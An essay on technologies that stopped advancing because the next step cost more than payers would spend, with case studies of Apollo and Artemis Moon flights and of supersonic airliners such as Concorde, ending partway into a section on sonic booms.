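# Technologies that stopped because the next step cost too much, and what they suggest about AI

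## What counts as an economic halt

An economic halt occurs when a technology stops advancing because nobody who could pay for the next step thinks it is worth the money. Engineers know how to take that step, or at least know enough to estimate its cost. The usual candidates are crewed flights to the Moon after 1972, supersonic airliners, and the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the US Congress cancelled in 1993. Such a halt has long seemed possible in chipmaking, where each new generation of factory costs more than the last. Companies have improved artificial intelligence (AI) models largely by spending more on each one, and that spending could in principle stop while the models were still getting better.

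Whether a technology has stopped depends on what aspect of its performance one measures. The *next step* is the next definite advance on a stated measure, such as a faster airliner, a larger collider or a more capable AI model. The *payer* is the government, company, customers or investors who must finance that step.

### Economic, technical and legal halts

Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine at any price. A canal from the Pacific to the Atlantic across the continental United States would break no law of physics, but nobody digs one. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, used this pair to tell a physical limit from an economic one. (He went on to argue that innovation as a whole was nearing its economic limit, a much more contestable claim, and the distinction does not depend on it.)

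In an *economic halt*, progress stops because those who could pay for a feasible next step judge that it is not worth the cost to them. This happened in the 2020s with 8K televisions, which have four times as many pixels as 4K ones. Several companies sold them, but few people bought them. Gizmodo's *Sorry, 8K TVs Have Flopped* cites an analyst's 2024 estimate that only 1.6 million had been sold since 2015, and its reviewer could hardly tell 8K from 4K even with material filmed for the higher resolution. *Whatever happened to 8K TVs?* (Godwin, 2026) gives a similar explanation for the poor sales: there is almost nothing to watch in 8K, and viewers usually can't see the difference. LG Display stopped making 8K panels. According to the technology site Stuff, the company said that its "technical readiness is already complete" and that it would respond whenever customers decided the time was right.

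A *technical halt* occurs when a technology stops because no known design can achieve the next step at any price. The ordinary filament bulb reached one. A hotter filament gives whiter light and more light per unit of electricity, so for a century engineers improved bulbs by running the filament hotter. Tungsten has the highest melting point of the practical filament materials, about 3,680 kelvin, but it evaporates too fast to be useful above about 3,000 kelvin. *Basic Physics of the Incandescent Lamp (Lightbulb)* (MacIsaac, Kanner and Anderson, 1999) gives the resulting efficiencies in lumens per watt, the visible light produced per watt of power. Tungsten at its melting point could yield at most 52. Studio lamps reached 33, and a household bulb built to last 1,000 hours produced 14.5, with less than a tenth of its radiation in the visible range.

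In a *legal halt*, a rule forbids the next step or its main use. Anyone who can build an electric bicycle can build one that assists the rider at 35 kilometres per hour. But on Irish roads, the Government of Ireland counts a vehicle as an e-bike only if its motor delivers no more than 250 watts and cuts off before 25 kilometres per hour. Above those limits it is an e-moped. The limits come from an EU regulation on motorcycles and mopeds, and the European Commission's *Commission interpretation of the categorisation of cycles designed to pedal* (2016) confirms that the regulation does not cover pedal cycles within them. The rule does not ban the faster machine, but it removes what made it attractive, its legal treatment as a bicycle.

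### When a payer takes the next step

A payer takes a step when two things hold together. The part of the benefit that reaches the payer, its *captured return*, must exceed the cost, and the cost must lie within the payer's means. In symbols, with B for the step's total benefit to everyone, s for the share of it that the payer captures, C for the cost and M for the most that the payer can spend or borrow:

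s × B > C, and C ≤ M

The payer estimates all of these beforehand and can be wrong. A government may also count prestige, votes or military strength as part of the return, so the same step can be worth taking for a government but not for a company.

Society as a whole gains from the step whenever B is greater than C. The payer gains only when s × B is greater than C, which is a stricter condition because s is nearly always below one. When C falls between s × B and B, the payer will refuse a step that is worth more to society than it costs.

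In an invented example, a seed company knows how to breed a wheat variety that yields more than any now sold. Breeding and field trials would cost 200 million dollars. Farmers and bread buyers would gain 1,000 million dollars over time, for a net gain to society of 800 million. But farmers can replant part of each harvest, so the company would sell most of them seed only once. It expects to capture 12 percent of the benefit, or 120 million dollars. Although it has 500 million to spend, it decides not to develop the variety. The table changes one or two of these figures at a time and keeps the plant science the same.

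| Invented situation | Captured return ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | Payer's means ($ million) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 120 | 200 | 500 | Refused |
| Field trials become cheaper | 120 | 100 | 500 | Taken |
| A new law gives breeders a royalty on resown seed | 250 | 200 | 500 | Taken |
| The same law, but a smaller company | 250 | 200 | 150 | Refused |
| A government pays and counts its own citizens' gains | 800 | 200 | 500 | Taken |

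The smaller company would profit from the step but cannot raise the money, so a lender could end the halt. A lender could not help the first company, which already has the money.

The best-known estimate of how much innovators capture comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004), which concluded that producers kept only a "minuscule fraction" of the social returns from technological advances between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the benefit went to consumers. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of his work from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the fraction as about 2.2 percent, which he derived from an initial share of about 7 percent that shrinks over time. A payer who expected to keep only 2.2 percent would not fund a step unless its total value was about 45 times its cost. This calculation is rough, because the 2.2 percent is an average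 for a whole economy and covers only innovations that somebody did finance. A company with a strong patent or no rivals may keep far more.

Payers can also overestimate the return they will capture. According to the same summary, a rise of about 6 trillion dollars in the share value of "new economy" companies, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000, would have made sense if their productivity growth had jumped sharply and they had kept 90 percent of the surplus they created. That share is wildly optimistic compared with 2.2 percent. Investors who expect to capture a high return will pay for steps that the condition, applied with hindsight, would have ruled out, and a halt may then come only when they revise that expectation.

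### Four questions for judging a halt

The definitions are easy to state and awkward to apply, because companies and governments rarely give a clean account of why they stopped. Four questions help:

1. Had anyone demonstrated the step, or its parts? A working prototype is the best evidence that a step was feasible. Failing that, each of the main components should have worked somewhere, even if nobody had put them together.
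2. Would more money at the time have bought it? The money has to be for building. Money for research buys only a chance of finding a design, and almost any technical halt would look economic if a hypothetical century of research counted as "more money".
3. Did a payer refuse after seeing the cost? A recorded decision, such as a cancelled budget line or a withdrawn order, is much stronger evidence than a project that nobody ever proposed.
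4. Did work resume after a change of price, payer or rule, without a new discovery? If it did, the missing thing was probably never knowledge.

For 8K television, the evidence is good on the first three questions. The sets were in the shops, LG Display could have gone on making panels, and buyers saw the price and mostly declined. LG listed its last 86-inch 8K model at $5,300, and Gizmodo found it on sale for less than half that. The question about resumption can't be answered while a halt lasts. A technology that never resumes may still have stopped for economic reasons, perhaps because the price never fell far enough or because the step was never worth much to anyone.

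The filament bulb reached a physical limit rather than an economic one. Nobody had shown a solid filament running above tungsten's melting point, and no amount of money would have produced one. According to HumanProgress, which draws on figures compiled by Nordhaus, the filament bulb rose from 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 to about 14 in 1990, and compact fluorescent bulbs, which do not rely on a glowing wire, went far beyond that in 1992. This *restart*, meaning the resumption of progress together with the change that made it possible, came from a different design. Whether those years count as a halt or a change of method depends on whether one measures the efficiency of filament bulbs or of electric lighting in general.

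### Why the line blurs

Physical limits usually make each improvement to a technology more expensive than the last, and seldom stop progress all at once. Chip designers, for example, found that faster processor clocks produced more heat than they could cheaply remove.

Makers of household bulbs stopped at 14.5 lumens per watt for economic reasons, when studio lamps had reached 33. A hotter filament would have been more efficient but would have burned out sooner, so they compromised between the price of electricity and the nuisance of replacing bulbs. MacIsaac and colleagues note that krypton was the preferred filling gas but cost too much for anything except specialty lamps such as traffic signals, so ordinary bulbs used argon. These choices were all economic, although efficiency also had an upper limit that did not depend on cost.

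The limit of 52 lumens per watt applied only to bare hot tungsten. In 1999 manufacturers were developing coatings that reflect infrared radiation back onto the filament, and MacIsaac and colleagues expected lamps with these coatings to exceed that limit eventually.

In the twentieth century, physicists learned to make gold from other elements, as alchemists had tried to do for centuries, but the energy required costs far more than the gold is worth. By the definitions used here, this is an economic halt, because the step is feasible and nobody will pay for it. The cost is high because of nuclear physics, though, and no subsidy or change of law would alter that.

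The most helpful evidence is how cost changes as performance rises. Twice the money would have dug roughly twice the length of canal. With the filament, each further degree shortens the bulb's life more than the one before, and no amount of money can keep the filament working past its melting point. Many real cases fall between these and are best described as feasible up to some level, at a cost that was climbing steeply when the payer gave up.

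### Exits, slowdowns and the record of plateaus

One company leaving a field does not halt it. TCL left the 8K market in 2023 and Sony in 2025, yet Samsung announced a new 8K model for 2026. But the decline goes beyond those two withdrawals. SamMobile (2026) reports that the industry's 8K Association shrank from 33 member companies at the end of 2022 to 16, and that only one manufacturer, AU Optronics, still makes the panels. The field has not quite stopped, but it would if one or two more companies left. By contrast, supersonic passenger flight stopped as soon as Concorde's two airlines retired it in 2003, because no other supersonic airliner was in service.

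A slowdown also differs from a halt, but people who count halts sometimes include slowdowns. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, made the most direct attempt at a count in *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023). The paper covers 11 series of performance data, including tractor fuel efficiency, land speed records, bridge spans and the highest altitude people have reached. The group found 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, which lasted from 5 to 53 years and averaged 21.

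AI Impacts looked for visible changes in the graphs and did no statistical analysis. Its total of 18 plateaus includes two periods when, by its own description, progress in particle accelerator energy slowed but did not stop. The other 16 average about 22 years, but at least three of them were still going when the data ended, so their true lengths are greater. The 11 series are also not a random sample. Some come from a 1981 book by Devendra Sahal, a scholar of technological change, and the others from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden jumps in progress, which may well favour technologies that plateau and then jump. The count still supports the modest claim that long plateaus are common even in technologies that later advance. Plateaus can also follow fast progress. Lasers raised the record for light intensity by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and the record then did not move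 for 19 years.

The count doesn't show how many of these plateaus were economic, because AI Impacts lists possible causes without assigning them to cases. Physical limits would produce technical halts, and regulation would produce legal ones. Economic halts could come from a change in prices, as when cheap fuel weakens the incentive to build efficient tractors, or from a shift of research effort elsewhere, as in the Second World War. Limits on the size of the system that uses the technology could produce any of the three kinds of halt.

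*Technological guideposts and innovation avenues* (1985) also describes the remaining cause, which is the exhaustion of what Sahal calls a technological guidepost. A guidepost is a basic design that keeps its few essential features while engineers make many small improvements. Progress stops when they reach the best version of that design and restarts when somebody introduces another. The filament bulb is a close example. Such a plateau is technical as long as nobody has the new design. If the design exists but nobody will finance it, the halt is economic, though the graph looks the same.

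It is hard to establish afterwards why a technology stopped, even when there is a likely cause. According to AI Impacts, the record height for a structure did not rise for 46 years from 1963. In June 1965 the US Federal Communications Commission announced, in a policy statement that FindLaw reproduces, that it would presume antenna towers above 2,000 feet (610 metres) to be against the public interest. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Chapter 6. Aeronautical Studies* likewise requires officials to treat any proposed structure above that height as a hazard to aircraft unless its sponsor makes a compelling case to the contrary. These rules look like a likely cause of the halt, but they did not apply to building in other countries, and neither AI Impacts nor the two agencies draw the connection. Perhaps few people anywhere wanted a taller tower enough to pay for it.

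## Crewed flights to the Moon, 1961 to 2026

Between July 1969 and December 1972 the US space agency, NASA, landed twelve astronauts on the Moon in six flights of its Apollo programme. Nobody has landed there since. When NASA stopped, it had working spacecraft, trained crews and two giant Saturn V rockets that it never flew. This was an economic halt by almost any test, because engineers had already landed crews six times, the government recorded its refusals of further flights, and no scientific discovery was needed before a crew flew around the Moon again in 2026. It is puzzling that the government refused more flights just as they had become cheap. Going back later cost tens of billions of dollars before any crew launched.

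### What Apollo cost, and when the money came

In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviet Union to the Moon. He wanted a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win", and a month later he asked Congress to pay for a landing before the end of the decade. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, the United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Including the two-man Gemini flights and the robotic probes that prepared for Apollo, the total was $28 billion, or $338 billion in 2025 dollars.

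In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, Dreier (2019) describes how he rebuilt these totals from NASA's old budget submissions. The often-quoted figure of about $20 billion leaves out space centres, ground facilities and civil servants' salaries. With those included, his total is within 1.6 percent of the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in 1973. The conversion to present dollars is less certain because it depends on the choice of price index. Dreier used NASA's index for aerospace projects, and the ordinary consumer index would give a smaller number.

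NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4 percent in 1966 and had fallen to about 1 percent by 1975. The head of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, writing in Big Think, says Apollo alone peaked at 4 percent. That is probably too high, since Apollo and its related programmes took about three-fifths of NASA's spending in those years.

Apollo's spending also peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. Part of the fall that followed was normal, because a space programme has to pay for designing and testing its rockets, and for building factories and launch pads, years before anyone flies. Unusually, nothing replaced Apollo's development work as it finished. NASA had hoped to use Apollo hardware for longer stays on the Moon and for stations in orbit, but President Lyndon Johnson and Congress, who were also paying for the Vietnam War and large domestic programmes, cut back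 most of those plans.

In August 1968, almost a year before Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon, NASA's administrator James Webb declined to buy parts for a sixteenth and seventeenth Saturn V. Without new orders, production would end once the rockets already ordered were built. Webb's successor, Thomas Paine, suspended production indefinitely in January 1970, and from then on NASA could not replace the rockets it used.

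### The price of one more flight

Because of that shortage, NASA cancelled Apollo 20 on 4 January 1970 so that it could use the rocket to launch Skylab, its first space station. On 2 September Paine cancelled two more landings after Congress had cut the agency's budget again, to about $3.3 billion from more than $5 billion in the mid-1960s. He removed the flights then numbered 15 and 19 and renumbered the rest, which is why people usually call the cancelled flights Apollo 18 and 19. NASA expected these two cancellations to save about $42 million that fiscal year, out of an Apollo budget of more than $900 million.

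That is a startlingly small sum beside the cost of the programme. Whether a Moon landing was expensive depended entirely on how much of the work somebody had already paid for:

| Cost counted | Then-current dollars |
|---|---|
| The whole Apollo programme | $25.8 billion |
| The programme's total divided by its six landings | $4.3 billion |
| Apollo 11 alone, with its rocket and spacecraft | about $355 million |
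| One flight cancelled in September 1970, saving in the first year | about $21 million |

The Apollo 11 figure is approximate and comes from the enthusiast site Apollo11Space. Later missions, which carried an electric car and stayed longer, cost somewhat more. The last row understates the saving, because two more flights would have kept launch crews and mission control on the payroll for another year or more. Even so, most of the money for those flights had been spent before Paine cancelled them. The two unused Saturn Vs ended up in pieces in museums.

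### Why success ended the programme

Kennedy's question shows that the government wanted Apollo to beat the Soviet Union. The first landing achieved nearly all of that, and a seventh or eighth could add very little. Further flights had real scientific value, and lunar scientists protested against the cancellations, but the findings would have gone to researchers everywhere and won few votes for the politicians who had to approve the money. Although the cost of another flight had dropped enormously, the return to the government had dropped even more.

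In its budget proposal of 1973, NASA wrote that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and asked for no Apollo money for fiscal 1974.

According to Big Think, a 1969 NASA report proposed going much further, with a Moon base and a crewed flight to Mars within 15 years. President Richard Nixon rejected most of the plan. This also weakened the case for the cheap flights, because nobody could now present them as preparation for the larger missions. They would bring back more rocks, but they would also expose more crews to danger.

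Danger is one of the rival explanations for the halt. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded aboard Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon and nearly killed the crew. Some senior NASA managers wanted to stop while the program was still a success, and the accident may have made the September cancellations easier to accept. But the accident can't explain the end of Saturn V production or the cancellation of Apollo 20, which both came earlier. Nixon later considered canceling Apollo 16 and 17 as well. Caspar Weinberger, his deputy budget director, argued against it in August 1971, Nixon agreed, and both missions flew in 1972.

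Public opinion was unfavourable too early to explain why Apollo stopped when it did. Through the 1960s, most Americans told pollsters that the Moon programme was not worth its cost, except around the time of the first landing. If unpopularity had been enough to stop Apollo, Congress would have stopped it in 1965. Unpopularity is better seen as having made the cuts politically safe once the government had other reasons for them.

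The Space Shuttle, a reusable vehicle for reaching low Earth orbit, did more to prolong the halt in Moon flights than to cause it. Nixon approved it in January 1972, after all the cancellations. Plans for a shuttle had contributed a little to them, because Paine had given up Moon flights partly to protect money for a shuttle and a station. The Shuttle could not leave low orbit, and for three decades it took much of NASA's money for human spaceflight.

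Budget pressure fits the dates best, but the country could have afforded to continue. The federal government had recently spent far more on Apollo each year, and the sums it saved in 1970 were tiny. It preferred to spend the money on other things. Boom's chief executive makes a similar argument in Big Think, saying that NASA built Apollo for a single victory and that political support disappeared once it came. His point about the single victory agrees with what NASA told Congress. His wider claim that the world would have been better off without Apollo needs more caution, because he promotes private aerospace as the remedy.

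### What disappeared during the gap

At its height Apollo employed around 400,000 people, most of them at outside companies. They later moved to other work, and the firms scrapped or reused the special tools. NASA kept the Saturn V's blueprints on microfilm, despite a popular story that it lost them, but the drawings didn't include the knowledge of the people who had used them. When young NASA engineers took apart one of the rocket's main engines around 2012, they found that workers had hand-fitted parts and made small fixes that nobody had written down. Many of the suppliers in the old parts lists were also gone.

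The halt itself made the next landing more expensive. In 1970 the government could have kept a planned landing for tens of millions of dollars in immediate spending. A few years later it would have had to pay for a new rocket, or for reopening the old production line, before it could fly again.

NASA tried to avoid the worst of this by using parts that companies still made. Its current Moon rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), uses engines and boosters adapted from the Shuttle, according to the agency's Office of Inspector General (NASA OIG, 2023). Any saving is hard to see in the spending figures. The Planetary Society's *The Cost of SLS and Orion* puts spending through 2022, the year of the rocket's first flight, at $23.8 billion for SLS, $20.4 billion for the Orion crew capsule and $5.7 billion for launch facilities. By April 2026 their combined cost had passed $55 billion, according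 to New Space Economy.

Each flight is also expensive. George Scott of the inspector general's office, testifying to Congress in January 2024, projected at least $4.2 billion per launch for the first four missions, on top of $42 billion of earlier development. Apollo 11 cost $355 million, which is about $3 billion in 2019 dollars, or closer to $4 billion in 2025 dollars using the aerospace index that Dreier prefers. The comparison is rough, but it understates the relative cost of SLS because only the Apollo figure includes a lander.

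It is uncertain how much of this the gap caused. Contracts that reimburse a company's costs gave it little reason to be frugal, and Congress had its own reasons for keeping Shuttle suppliers in business. But a low flight rate has done some of the same damage as the original halt. Artemis II had technical problems on the ground similar to those of Artemis I, the first SLS flight, more than three years earlier. The Space Review reported that Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said launching such a complex rocket every three years was "not a path to success". His reforms aim partly to rebuild the workforce's "muscle memory" through steady production, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). He wants a launch every ten months. Apollo averaged one every five months, according to NASA figures in Michigan Public (2026).

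### Plans to return

Two presidents tried to restart Moon landings before the present programme. In 1989 George H. W. Bush proposed returning to the Moon and going on to Mars. Cost estimates reached roughly $500 billion over several decades, and Congress gave the plan almost no funding. In 2004 his son George W. Bush set a new goal of landing by 2020, which became the Constellation programme. An expert panel found in 2009 that the programme needed about $3 billion a year more than NASA expected to get. President Barack Obama proposed cancelling it in 2010.

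Congress then ordered NASA to go on developing a rocket, a capsule and launch facilities without clearly defined missions for them, as NASA's Office of Inspector General noted in a later audit. This decision makes more sense if members of Congress valued not only exploration but also the jobs and contracts in their states, which they would get whether or not anyone reached the Moon.

In 2017 Donald Trump's first administration directed NASA back to the Moon, which gave the hardware a destination. The programme, soon named Artemis, had a landing date of 2024. Dreier observed in 2019 that the White House had asked for $1.6 billion on top of about $5 billion a year, a modest sum compared with Apollo's funding, and that either the spending or the expectations would have to change. In 2021 NASA's Office of Inspector General projected that the landing would slip by several years. Paul Martin, then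 the inspector general, told Congress in 2022 that the programme's costs were unsustainable.

Artemis II carried people around the Moon after a long gap in crewed flights there. It launched on 1 April 2026 with Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover, Christina Koch and the Canadian Jeremy Hansen, flew around the Moon without landing, and splashed down in the Pacific on 10 April. The four travelled farther from Earth than anyone before them, breaking a record that Apollo 13 had held for 56 years. Crewed landings on the Moon have not yet resumed.

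### The redesign of 2026 and the cancelled hardware

Before Artemis II flew, NASA changed its plan for the missions that would follow. An independent safety panel had judged the existing missions too risky, and two days later, CBS News reported, Isaacman announced a new sequence, which NASA (2026) set out on 27 February. Artemis III, which was to have been the first landing, became a 2027 test in Earth orbit, in which a crew in Orion will practise docking with one or both of the new commercial landers. The first landing moved to Artemis IV in 2028. NASA also chose to keep building one standard version of SLS instead of upgrading it. In March it gave up the Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, in favour of a base on the surface, although Congress had funded the Gateway only the year before (The Space Review, 2026).

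These choices left four large pieces of hardware without their original purpose. In June, NASA OIG's *Interim Memorandum, NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) reported that the combined value of their contracts had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion. This is the value of the contracts and not the amount that NASA had spent. The auditors also projected what would have happened if work had gone on:

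| System | Early contract value | Value when NASA stopped work | Projected cost at completion | Delivery date, planned and projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration Upper Stage, a stronger top stage for SLS | $962 million | almost $2.0 billion | $3.7 billion | March 2021; November 2028 |
| Universal Stage Adapter, to join the stage to Orion | $131 million | $353 million | $497 million | August 2021; May 2030 |
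| Mobile Launcher 2, a tower for the taller rocket | $383 million | almost $1.6 billion | $2.0 billion | March 2023; December 2026 |
| HALO, living quarters for the Gateway | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | no projection | May 2025; July 2031 |

For the first three systems, the projected costs exceed the contract values by about $2.2 billion, though the auditors described their projections as illustrations based on past trends, not full estimates. Much of the money had yet to be spent, whereas by September 1970 NASA had nearly paid for the hardware for the cancelled flights, so stopping saved little. NASA may still reuse some of the equipment from the three systems.

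The causes of the growth were mostly mundane. NASA ordered the launch tower before it had settled the design of the upper stage the tower would serve. It set a launch date for the HALO module despite estimating a less than 1 percent chance of meeting it. In 2025, a subcontractor found corrosion throughout the module's structure.

### New payers and an old motive

The main change in who pays is in the landers, which SpaceX and Blue Origin own and are developing partly with their own money, in the hope of finding other customers. NASA buys rides on them under fixed-price contracts. Ex Terra's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs* reports that NASA has committed nearly $7 billion to lander development since 2019 and expects to spend more than $18 billion through fiscal 2030. The inspector general found in March that this approach had kept contract costs under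 control, but SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* describes SpaceX's lander as well behind schedule. Fixed-price contracts also don't always last. HALO had one from 2021 until 2024, when NASA went back to reimbursing the contractor's costs.

As under Kennedy, the American government wants to land astronauts on the Moon before a rival does. China plans to land its own by 2030, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan* (2026) calls getting there first a key motivation for the American plan. In a speech published as *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026), Isaacman spoke openly of a new space race and promised no more programmes "too big to fail, too costly to succeed". A race can quickly increase what the government gains from a landing, but that gain can disappear once somebody has won, as it did after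 1969.

The Moon base is meant to give NASA a reason to keep flying, since it would need regular crews and supplies. The Center Square puts its cost at about $20 billion over seven years, but NASA has not given a total for the whole effort. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is still asking for the kind of full cost estimate it first recommended in December 2019 (GAO, 2026). So Congress is deciding whether to pay for the next step without a reliable figure for its cost.

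The schedule is already tight. NASA first planned Artemis III for the middle of 2027, but a slip was reported in the spring (Space.com, *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027*). In September Isaacman told employees that the mission was about three months late and that summer 2027 was the best case (Sauers, *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*, 2026). NASA still had no firm launch date at the October briefing (Wall, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, 2026), though technicians joined the rocket's core to its boosters five days later. NASA will choose between the two landers after testing them (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026). The explosion of Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket led NASA to look for another launcher for the company's first landers (Spaceflight Now, *NASA head urges new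 launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers*, 2026). Spacesuits are another concern because only one supplier remains (NASA OIG, *Semiannual Report*, 2026). In February NASA was aiming for a first landing in early 2028. By October the goal was the end of that year (Aviation Week, *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans*, 2026).

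## Supersonic airliners, 1956 to 2026

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together, first flew in March 1969, four months before the first Moon landing. It carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, and no airliner has flown that fast since. Today's jets cruise at about the speed of the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958. Both governments wanted Concorde partly for prestige, as the American government had wanted Apollo. But Concorde also needed commercial customers, and too few airlines bought it and too few passengers paid to fly on it.

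### Why a supersonic seat costs more

An aircraft in level flight needs lift equal to its weight and thrust equal to its drag. Its lift-to-drag ratio is therefore the weight each unit of thrust supports. At ordinary speeds, drag comes mostly from air rubbing against the skin and from the wake the wings leave as they produce lift. An aircraft flying faster than sound also creates shock waves, which add resistance called wave drag.

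Küchemann, an aerodynamicist at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, helped develop the slender triangular wing that Concorde later used. In *Aircraft Shapes and Their Aerodynamics for Flight at Supersonic Speeds*, he divided wave drag into a part that depends on the aircraft's volume and a part that depends on its lift. For a well-shaped body, the volume part rises with the square of the volume and falls with the fourth power of the length, so a supersonic airliner has to be long and thin. Concorde seated about 100 passengers, with two seats on either side of a single aisle.

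Küchemann also gave a rule of thumb for the lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) that a supersonic aircraft should reach if it is to cross the Atlantic:

L/D = 4(M + 3) / M

Here M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. The formula gives 10 at Mach 2, 8 at Mach 3, and 18 at about Mach 0.85, the cruising speed of a Boeing 747. Küchemann meant the rule for supersonic flight, but 18 is within the range of 15 to 25 that he gave for conventional long-range aircraft. He called the formula's values "good" and thought that slightly lower ones would probably do, though engineers often treat the formula as an estimate of the best achievable ratio. Concorde's ratio was a little over 7.

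Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio was less than half the 747's, so it needed more than twice the thrust for the same weight. But it also flew more than twice as fast, as the essay *Concorde An Engineering Failure* points out. Fuel per mile depends on the product of speed and lift-to-drag ratio, which is about 14 for Concorde and 15 for the 747. Drag alone would therefore not have made Concorde burn much more fuel per mile for each tonne of its weight.

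The engines made a bigger difference. According to Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner* (2018), Concorde's Olympus engines burned 1.2 pounds of fuel per hour for each pound of thrust at Mach 2, while modern airliner engines burn less than 0.55. An ordinary airliner engine uses a large fan to push a lot of air backwards fairly slowly, which is efficient and quiet. At supersonic speed, an engine creates drag by slowing the air it takes in, and the drag increases with the amount of air. So the Olympus took in less air and pushed it out faster, which worked very well at Mach 2 but was extremely loud at take-off.

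The structure and fuel also weighed so much that passengers and cargo could make up only about 6 percent of Concorde's weight, compared with 20 percent for a 747. If Concorde's range had been 2 percent shorter, it could not have crossed the Atlantic.

PBS's *Aircraft Specifications*, a classroom handout, has the figures for a rough comparison of the fuel airliners burn per person between London and New York, a distance of 5,547 kilometres. Concorde burned 6,771 US gallons an hour at 2,160 kilometres an hour, or about 3.1 gallons per kilometre. Multiplying the fuel per kilometre by the distance and dividing by the number of people aboard gives each person's share.

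| | Concorde | Boeing 747-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-to-drag ratio by Küchemann's rule | 10 | 18 |
| Average take-off weight (tonnes) | 185 | 340 |
| Passengers and crew | 109 | 423 |
| Fuel burned per hour (US gallons) | 6,771 | 3,638 |
| Speed used (km/h) | 2,160 | 826 |
| Fuel for the crossing (US gallons) | 17,400 | 24,400 |
| Fuel per person (US gallons) | 160 | 58 |

Concorde used less fuel than the 747 to cross the ocean, but it carried only a quarter as many people. The calculation also understates Concorde's fuel use, because it assumes Mach 2 from one airport to the other. A real trip took about three and a half hours, including slow stretches at each end that burned a lot of fuel. At the same hourly rate, a trip of that length would use about 217 gallons per person, nearly four times the 747's figure.

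Most of the penalty comes just above the speed of sound. A graph in *The Supersonic Conundrum* shows Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio falling markedly up to about Mach 1.2 and then staying nearly level. Designers therefore had good reason to go on to Mach 2, which saved passengers much more time. They stopped there because friction with the air at higher speeds would have made the aircraft too hot for ordinary aluminium alloys.

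### Three government programmes

In November 1956 a British committee began to study supersonic transport. Three years later it reported that an airliner was feasible, that airlines might buy 150 to 500, and that work should start at once. Britain had lost the market for jet airliners to Boeing and Douglas and saw a chance to compete again. France wanted to depend less on American technology. In 1962 the two governments signed a treaty to build the aircraft together, which had no provision for either to withdraw.

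The partners first estimated the cost at £150 million to £170 million. By 1973 the estimate had grown about fivefold, and it soon passed £1 billion, though inflation accounts for some of the increase. The partners built a production line in each country and redesigned the aircraft several times as it grew heavier. They also had to test nearly everything, because nobody had kept an aircraft of this size at Mach 2 for hours. The test flights took over 5,000 hours, more than three times as many as the 747's. Taxpayers in the two countries paid for nearly all of this.

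American Airlines once forecast that US carriers alone would operate 200 supersonic aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Why Returning To Supersonic Commercial Travel Is Far From Certain*. At one point airlines held options on more than 100 Concordes. But in January 1973 Pan Am and TWA dropped their options, and nearly every other airline followed. The oil crisis later that year raised the price of fuel. By then the 747 had made crossing the Atlantic much cheaper, and most passengers preferred a low fare to a fast flight, much as customers of AI companies may settle for a cheaper model. The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, including prototypes, and 14 entered service with British Airways and Air France. Both airlines were state-owned and paid far less than the aircraft had cost to build.

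Development costs of £1 billion would have come to £5 million per aircraft if spread over 200 aircraft, but over 14 they came to about £71 million each, not including the cost of building them. In 1979 the governments gave up trying to sell more, closed the assembly lines and destroyed the tools.

The Tupolev Tu-144 first flew in December 1968, a few months before Concorde. Soviet designers did not have to worry much about profit, and the country's great distances made speed attractive. But the Tu-144 needed its afterburners, which inject extra fuel into the exhaust, throughout supersonic flight, while Concorde cruised without them. The extra fuel use limited the Tu-144's range to about 1,600 miles at first, though later engines raised it to about 3,300. Its air conditioning was so loud that passengers passed each other notes. After a Tu-144 crashed at an air show in 1973, Soviet officials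 increasingly doubted that the program was worth the money. Aeroflot, the state airline, carried passengers on the plane only briefly and abandoned it for good in 1983 because it cost too much to run.

The American programme never produced an aircraft. President Kennedy announced it in June 1963, the day after Pan Am reserved six Concordes, and the government chose Boeing's design, the 2707, at the end of 1966. The 2707 was to carry 250 to 300 people at nearly three times the speed of sound. Boeing first proposed wings that would swing outwards for landing and fold back for speed, but they made the aircraft too heavy to cross the Atlantic, and in 1968 the company started again with a fixed wing.

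The finances were worse than the engineering. Boeing paid for all of the 747's development, but it objected to paying even a quarter of the cost of the 2707. In late 1969 the government imposed a stricter limit on engine noise, which required a heavier engine and a larger wing. The aircraft would now weigh 100,000 pounds more than a 747, carry two-thirds as many passengers and cost twice as much to buy. Boeing told the Department of Transportation that it no longer planned to put it into production. Environmental groups campaigned hard against the 2707 and deserve some credit for the 1971 vote in Congress that ended its funding, but Boeing had already lost interest. The government had spent more than $800 million, and the project had produced a wooden mock-up but no finished aircraft.

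### Sonic booms and the ban of 1973

The shock waves from a supersonic aircraft merge as they travel and reach the ground as a loud double bang, the sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft as long as it flies supersonically, so everyone along the route hears it.

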